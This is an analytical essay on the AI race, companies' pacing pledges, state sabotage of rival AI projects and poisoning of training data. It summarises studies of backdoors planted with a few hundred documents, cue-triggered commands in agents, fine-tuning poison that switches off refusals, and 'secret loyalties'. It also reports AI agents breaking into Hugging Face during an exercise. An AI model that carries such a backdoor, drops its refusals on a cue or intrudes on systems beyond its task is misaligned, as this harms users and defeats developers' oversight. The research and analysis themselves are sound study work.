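The most obvious racers are therefore other US companies. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay gives up about half of a three-month lead over a competitor, or a quarter to an eighth of a six- to twelve-month lead. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

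The careless developer may be one of the leaders. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what VOA describes as a safety exercise. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegations that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and even if true, they don't prove that pressure from competitors was the cause. But OpenAI is a leading developer, and under the model we would expect trouble there when the lead is narrow.

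### What one company gains by slowing down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a company's remark, apparently Anthropic's, that a pause by a single developer would mostly change who is in the lead.

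The race model is more encouraging, at least if the others can see the commitment and believe it. In the earlier example with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams know nothing about capabilities. If one binds itself to total safety, its rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82, since it no longer has to outdo a reckless opponent. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, but the result follows from their assumptions. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but always safely, so the race is worth 0.33 to it instead of 0.25.

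But the careful team would then be tempted to cheat. Once its rival has settled on 0.82, the careful team could raise its own expected value to about 0.43 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.7. A rival that expects this will not relax in the first place. Whether pledges can slow a race therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can check them.

### The pacing pledges and what became of them

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

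1. Every company should give independent evaluators inside it the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry should work together to control the pace.
3. The United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same for his company, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release.

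In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's version of the first step was narrower than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and the material they will see, including training data, source code and unfinished models. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because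 they are unfavourable.

However, these evaluators have less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

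thezvi thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered the full promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. That is a reasonable thing for a company to worry about, but it is also a direct effect of competition on a safety commitment.

Anthropic has gone further in slowing its own work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

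Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research can continue during that time. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each model before it helps build the next.

Anthropic gave something up to take these measures, which makes them better evidence than a statement of support. But it has not left the race. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models after September, on the grounds that they had promised to slow down, not to stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has since paused further general releases of frontier models until it can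 detect misuse better.

The developers' joint commitments concern oversight more than speed. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. After a meeting in early December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither requirement limits how fast a company can train its next model.

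A shared limit on speed would be much harder to enforce. The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so the limits on their access affect enforcement as well as public relations.

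Openness carries a risk in the race model because knowledge of capabilities makes the teams less careful. But evaluators could report on a company's precautions without publishing how close it is to its next breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have shown less enthusiasm for slowing down than the companies have. Alberto quotes Donald Trump, who responded to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development. If each government really sees the other's success as total defeat, its enmity is close to 1.

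The US and China nevertheless agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, but that they would go on competing for supremacy (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

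Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, and China's official news agency reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China opposed the rules (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The leaders parted without settling the dispute over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Straits Times expected a fourth summit of the year in Miami in December.

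An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't make either side train its models more slowly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before setting up a channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. The talks may do more good by changing what each side believes about the danger. If the KU Leuven model is right, a side that is behind has a better reason to slow down if it learns how badly its rival's systems have misbehaved than if it runs short of chips.

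### Why shared ruin deters a racer less than a wrecker

A group with an enmity of 0.7 would lose by wrecking its rival's aligned AI, and would get nothing in return for the disaster. In the race model, two developers with the same enmity would accept a 29% risk of disaster if they knew nothing about capabilities, and a 54% risk if they knew everything about them. Unlike the saboteur, a developer that skimps on safety improves its chance of the outcome it likes best, and it may still avoid disaster.

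Developers who race also tend to believe that they will avoid disaster. Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why the company would find out in time if it were wrong.

Even mild overconfidence makes disaster much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams judge the danger correctly. Suppose instead that two teams with µ = 1, who know nothing about capabilities, both think the risk at every level of safety is four-fifths of its true value. By the same calculation, the true risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from 0% to 25% at an enmity of 0.5. If they think the risk is half its true value, they drop every precaution at either level of enmity, and disaster is certain.

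A developer can try to discourage blackmail by refusing to make concessions, but a racer isn't asking for any. It implicitly threatens to keep racing even if others slow down, and this threat is believable whenever the racer gains from cutting corners. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities and µ = 1, this happens at any enmity above 0.5, far below the level that would make deliberate wrecking worthwhile.

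Fear of disaster can still restrain a developer in the race. Suppose a developer values its own success at 100, its rival's at 30 and a disaster at 0. It would lose 70 if its rival won and 100 in a disaster, so its enmity is 0.7. If it comes to see a disaster as being as bad as its own success is good, at −100, it would lose 200 in a disaster, and its enmity falls to 0.35. When both developers make this change, the risk of disaster falls from 29% to zero if they know nothing about capabilities, but only from 54% to 31% if they can see exactly how close the race is.

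## States that attack a rival's AI project

A government that expects to lose the AI race can try to slow the leader down by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers can already do this to one another. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation and partly as advice on keeping the standoff stable.

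### Two reasons to fear the same project

They think a rival's project threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If it keeps control, it might develop weapons that make other countries' nuclear forces useless, for example by locating their submarines. If it loses control, the AI threatens everybody. Both dangers grow during what they call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research without human help. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if that made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

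The two fears combine simply on the enmity scale. If p is the chance that the rival loses control, its project is worth

(1 − p) × (1 − e)

to a state with enmity e. Suppose the state values the present standoff at 0.5. With an enmity of 0.7 and a 10% chance of losing control, the rival's project is worth 0.27 to it, so it would be glad to see the project stopped. An ally's project, at an enmity of 0.1, is worth 0.81 if the risk is 10% but only 0.45 if the risk is 50%. A reckless enough project therefore gives even friends a reason to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, likewise expect allies to be alarmed by a recursion.

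A state can attack a rival's AI project without wanting a misaligned AI. The fear that such an AI could ruin everyone discourages actors from sabotaging alignment, but it gives a state that wants to stop a dangerous project one more reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that such a state might climb:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
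2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders steal the model or quietly spoil its training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider the lower rungs relatively easy. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. Most AI companies have weak security, and no one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If these claims are right, the leaders of an AI project must assume that it will survive only as long as their rivals tolerate it.

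### What would have to hold

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a very similar arrangement called the Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep their AI capabilities low because they expect interference if they go further. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether this arrangement would arise or last.

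For the arrangement to last, a country has to detect and stop dangerous work within its rival's breakout time, which is how long the rival would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Suppose spies take three months to notice a forbidden project and saboteurs take two more months to stop it. A rival with a breakout time of four months would finish first. Inspections could speed up detection, and dismantling data centres could lengthen the breakout time. But an AI that can do AI research might make breakout very quick even with few chips, so countries might also have to delete their best systems, which would be hard to verify.

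Security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor the project and sabotage it. Every developer with a competitor has ordinary reasons to make its security stronger than that. Repeated attacks could also use up the available methods, as each side finds and fixes the weaknesses the other has exploited.

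Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high in this scenario and the danger of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the danger of war as medium and the danger of losing control as high if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. They prefer an international agreement under which countries could jointly halt dangerous AI work.

### Mistaking a cloud service for a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that states could see enough to know when to attack. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and can't be photographed. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised US officials in January 2025 because its makers had needed much less money and hardware than American developers. Foreign spies would also have to watch at least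 a dozen American developers, some with several sites, and a breakthrough at any of them could come faster than the spies could report it.

A state might miss a rival's real breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, believing they are for a superintelligence project. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that a state's spies would raise the alarm in 90% of the years when the rival was close and 10% of the years when it was not. Only about a third of the alarms would be real.

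Arnold fears that such uncertainty would reinforce itself. If each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack earlier. Both also have a reason to hide their progress and spread false information, since a project that looks less advanced is less likely to be attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but MAIM still relies on states recognising the right moment to intervene. Their better answer is that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, protecting its trade secrets. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification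 as preliminary but promising.

### Where the line is

Critics also complain that MAIM has no red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the intelligence recursion is one. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too fast for that line to be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines if necessary.

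They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

But recursive self-improvement could develop gradually, whereas a blackout is obvious when it happens. Developers already use their models to help build later ones, which is why Anthropic's 14-day wait before doing so matters. At some point, AI goes from assisting researchers to doing the research while people watch, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company had reached that point. Barnett and Scher ask for lines that outsiders can monitor, such as training a model that reaches a given level of hacking skill. That would be easier to test, provided the developer allowed testing.

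### What Stuxnet suggests about covert attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, as their precedent for covert sabotage. Barnett and Scher list US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme alongside American cyber sabotage in North Korea and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but it didn't end Iran's programme, and experts still dispute how much delay it caused. In September 2025, fifteen years after the worm was discovered, Hendrycks and Khoja described American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development as still under way.

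AI companies are probably softer targets than a guarded nuclear plant, and a few months' delay matters more to them. If American developers are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a similar attack on AI training that set them back nine months would wipe out most or all of the lead. However, a developer that notices tampering can return to a saved copy of its half-trained model, whereas Iran had to replace broken machines. Sabotage that goes unnoticed does more damage, but the developer may still see that the finished model is disappointing and train another.

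Covert attacks could therefore plausibly delay a leading developer by some months. Delaying it by years would require breaking in repeatedly while defenders learn from each attempt, and Stuxnet is poor evidence that anyone could do that.

### What the Gulf strikes suggest about physical ones

The evidence on physical attacks is more recent. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

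AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that one can take over when another fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack put two of the three zones in the UAE out of action. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attack disrupted about 60 services.

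The strikes did lasting damage to Amazon's cloud facilities. Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which took the whole region offline. In late April it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, but Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States.

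A middling military power can disable large data centres for at least half a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres' cooling units, generators and turbines stand in the open, so an attacker need not hit the computers. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are vulnerable.

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers are much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack a rival's AI project. Iran was retaliating in a war and doesn't seem to have been trying to stop superintelligence. An Iranian news agency said that Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work, and Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude. The Guards described another strike they claimed in Bahrain as revenge for assassinations, according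 to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. A country already under bombardment also has less to fear from retaliation than one at peace. And the sites were within easy reach of Iran, while most frontier training takes place in nuclear-armed countries separated by an ocean.

A strike would also affect an AI developer differently from AWS's customers. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most AWS customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region failed. A developer could keep copies of a half-trained model in another country, but it would need a second huge cluster of chips to continue training at the same speed. The strike might delay training by only weeks if the developer had that second cluster, but otherwise the delay could last as long as it took to rebuild.

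### Digging in

Iran later threatened an AI project by name. In April its armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target and showed its location on a map. The data centre is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, describes the Emirates' response. They will probably spread the later phases across the country, and they are considering air defences and underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going to plan.

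If the report is accurate, the threat changed the project but did not stop it. That matters for MAIM because a dispersed or buried project is harder to disable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data centre takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and pushes the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction, and hackers and insiders would remain a danger afterwards. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that spreading a large training run over several sites slows it down, because the chips constantly exchange results.

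Those costs make it unlikely that anyone will hide a frontier project quickly. But a project may not stay exposed for long, because a government that believes in MAIM has the strongest reason to accept the costs.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and Khoja would even treat fortifying a project despite demands for transparency as confirmation of hostile intent. But the Emirates have an obvious reason to protect their data centres other than seeking dominance, and the fortifications would look the same in a rival's satellite images whatever the motive.

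### How far it resembles nuclear deterrence

MAD deters attacks through the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop what a rival is building. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur would be.

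Sabotage can deter a state only if the state recognises it. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts it as an advantage that some attacks leave few signs and that training is unpredictable anyway. But a developer that blames a failed run on a bug learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate and tries again, so it is hard to see how a hidden attack could also serve as a warning.

A more damaging objection comes from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in a commentary for RAND, a US policy research organisation. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they point out that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. The threat then gives it little reason to halt. Suppose a state values winning the race at 1 and the present standoff at 0.5, and that sabotage would stop it 80% of the time, wasting an investment worth 0.05. Leaving aside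 the risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.55 to it:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55.

It would race even though it expected to fail. To deter it, the saboteurs would have to raise its loss from failure above 0.1, which means punishing the attempt as well as stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They say that MAIM can be useful even if a state decides to race, since the threat forces it to spend money on protection and steers it towards less dangerous methods. They add that escalating interference would show the state that its rivals are serious, and they doubt that any state would persist against it. They may be right, but by then the saboteurs would be threatening far more than the AI project, and the risk of war would be greater.

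Rehman and colleagues also warn of attacks based on faulty intelligence, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for dominance that provokes the threats. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to shift toward their view as officials understand what it could do. To keep a clash from spreading, they want states to explain their escalation ladders in advance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting large data centres far from cities.

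Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors restraint on both sides, mutual assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. All three reject MAIM's idea that safety comes from leaving projects exposed.

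### Whether a state would go through with it

Threats to take the mildest steps on the escalation ladder are easy to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja note that spying on foreign AI companies and preparing to hack them is part of what intelligence agencies do. The penalties for being caught are also usually bearable.

Suppose the state that values the standoff at 0.5 and its rival's project at 0.27 is considering a strike on the data centre of a rival great power. If the strike has an even chance of stopping the project for good, attacking is worth 0.385 before counting any retaliation, which is 0.115 more than letting the project continue. If the only possible retaliation is a war as bad as an AI disaster, the state gains by attacking as long as the chance of that war is below 30%. A state that puts the rival's chance of losing control at 50% instead of 10% would accept up to a 54% chance of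 war.

These figures assume that a successful attack stops the project permanently. Suppose it only delays the AI, and success is worth 0.35 instead of 0.5. The gain then falls to 0.04 and the acceptable chance of war to about 13%. Retaliation well short of war, such as sanctions or a matching attack on the attacker's own data centres, could easily outweigh that gain. The cases of Stuxnet and the Gulf suggest that delay is more realistic than a permanent stop, so the threat of a strike is much less credible than fear of superintelligence alone would make it.

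Historical precedent weakly supports the same conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Barnett and Scher observe that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a drastic step given current relations between the United States and China.

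Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nation with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a state is in the position of Fearon's declining power, so its rivals' promises of good behaviour would not reassure it.

### Attacks that make AI more dangerous

A state that attacks a rival's AI project out of fear of misaligned AI could make misaligned AI more likely, because slowing a leading rival shrinks its lead and gives it more reason to hurry. In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 0.7 and a lead of 0.5, the leader accepts a 29% risk of disaster. If sabotage cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 71%. If the attack also makes the two sides more hostile, raising enmity to 1, the risk is 80%.

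Some of the rungs also speed up the saboteur's own AI project. Arnold points out that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* places stealing a model on the same rung as covertly attacking training, but the thief gets a more advanced system than it could have built, perhaps without knowing how to keep it safe.

Tampering with training also risks making the rival's model more dangerous. The attacker wants the model to perform badly, but it can't easily check which abilities it has damaged. If the tampering spoiled the training that keeps the model within its limits but left its skills intact, the attacker would have helped create the kind of model it feared. If the attacker had also hidden the tampering well, the developer might release the model without knowing that anything was wrong.

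Even unsuccessful threats can interfere with safety work. A developer that expects foreign sabotage has good reason to restrict access for outsiders, including the independent evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit. It may also move security staff and computing power from studying the model to guarding it.

Delay can help if researchers use the time to make progress on alignment. Destroying chips serves this purpose better than corrupting a model because it leaves the researchers and their findings alone. But the surest way to destroy chips is to bomb the building they are in. Barnett and Scher add that a standoff between governments wouldn't remove the commercial reasons to rush, so misaligned AI could still come from a company that no foreign state had thought worth attacking.

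## Insiders and outsiders who corrupt a model

People can tamper with an AI's training without a government's backing, because developers train their models partly on text that anyone can put on the web, and employees handle the rest. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish damaging a model's abilities, which they call "sabotage", from making the model work for the attacker, which they call "subversion". Both are sabotage in the broader sense of the word.

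Developers test their models' abilities all the time, so they would probably notice one that had become less intelligent or less reliable. A subverted model might seem perfectly healthy. Banerjee and Aarne describe increasingly serious forms of subversion:

- A political bias, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, shows in the model's answers generally. Testers can find it by asking enough political questions.
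- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular cue, such as a phrase. Tests that don't include the cue will miss it.
- A secret loyalty leads the model to advance somebody's interests across many situations, using its own judgment about when and how. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough to scheme for an attacker like this, but that later ones may be.

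How much access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider can plant text there without breaking into anything, but can't control whether the developer collects it, whether it passes the filters or what the model learns from it. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most of the data they use for this is private, so an attacker usually has to be an employee or steal an employee's access.

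Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on post-training to succeed more often, because an insider knows what checks the data will go through and because companies may vet this data less strictly. They cite an experiment in which an AI checking the data failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given exact details of how the attack worked. They worry less about someone editing a finished model directly, since developers save copies throughout training and a sudden change would stand out.

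They consider states the most likely attackers, because states have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to attack, but think terrorist groups are less likely than states to succeed, since small budgets would push them towards crude poisoning of public data. They consider ordinary criminals unlikely to attack, because ransomware pays better.

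These are expert judgments to which Banerjee and Aarne attach no probabilities, and nobody has a count of attempts from which to calculate a rate. Their ranking also covers attacks of every kind, including by a state that wants an enemy's drones to miss, so it is little help in estimating how often people would attack because they objected to an AI's values.

### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, at least for a simple backdoor, an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the model's training set is. Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount to plant in a large model's training data.

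The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, trying to make each model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training text, but the extra clean text made almost no difference to how well the backdoor worked.

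Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution. It probably also helps that the cue is rare, because clean text then rarely contradicts what the model learned about it.

They found the same pattern when they made a model switch from English to German after a cue, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample answers. In one fine-tuning test, a model learned to refuse harmful requests except when the cue was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Switching off a limit that the makers intended is closer to an attack on alignment, but it requires access to the fine-tuning data.

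The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from the gibberish experiment, which shows much less about alignment. A model that produces nonsense after a strange phrase malfunctions in one situation, but it isn't pursuing anyone else's goals, and anyone who sees the nonsense will know something is wrong. Souly and colleagues say that more complicated behaviour might need more data. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, which every commercial chatbot goes through.

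### Whether later training removes the damage

Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that the ones that make a model produce gibberish survived two types of post-training. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In the same year, Hubinger and colleagues found in their study of "sleeper agents" that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they hadn't planted these backdoors during pretraining.

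The newer results disagree. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a general preference, which is closer to what a propagandist would want. They added text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave a statement favouring that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

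The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of how to follow instructions, and most of the effect disappeared. The table gives the gap between poisoned and clean models, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Gap after pretraining | Gap after clean instruction training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
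| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

These are averages over only three pairs of companies, so the difference between the two largest models may mean little. But both kept much less of the poison than the smallest model did.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports almost the opposite for a backdoor. The researchers poisoned pretraining data so that AI agents would issue a particular command when they met a cue. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived three rounds of clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and it worked more often in larger models. Without the cue, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did ordinary tasks as well as clean agents. A second version of the poison was much less effective.

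*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a backdoor that was inserted during fine-tuning and made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) made the backdoor work over 90% of the time. However, in tests with a lower share of poisoned examples, preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled the backdoor.

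These results may be more consistent than they seem. Training that never includes a rare command has little chance to correct how the model responds to it, so that response can survive. A preference between two companies affects many ordinary answers, so clean training has more chances to correct it. The preference training that disabled the refusal backdoor covered how to handle harmful requests, so it acted directly on the behaviour the attacker had changed.

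The amounts of poison also differ. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.1% of the training text would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used, about 600 times the 250 that produced gibberish. Graf and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, and at their lowest rate, the model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on about as much poison as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. Its preference shifted by 11 points, of which 2 remained after instruction training. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents can leave a backdoor that survives post-training, or that any amount of planted text can give a leading commercial model new values.

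### Attempts on real chatbots

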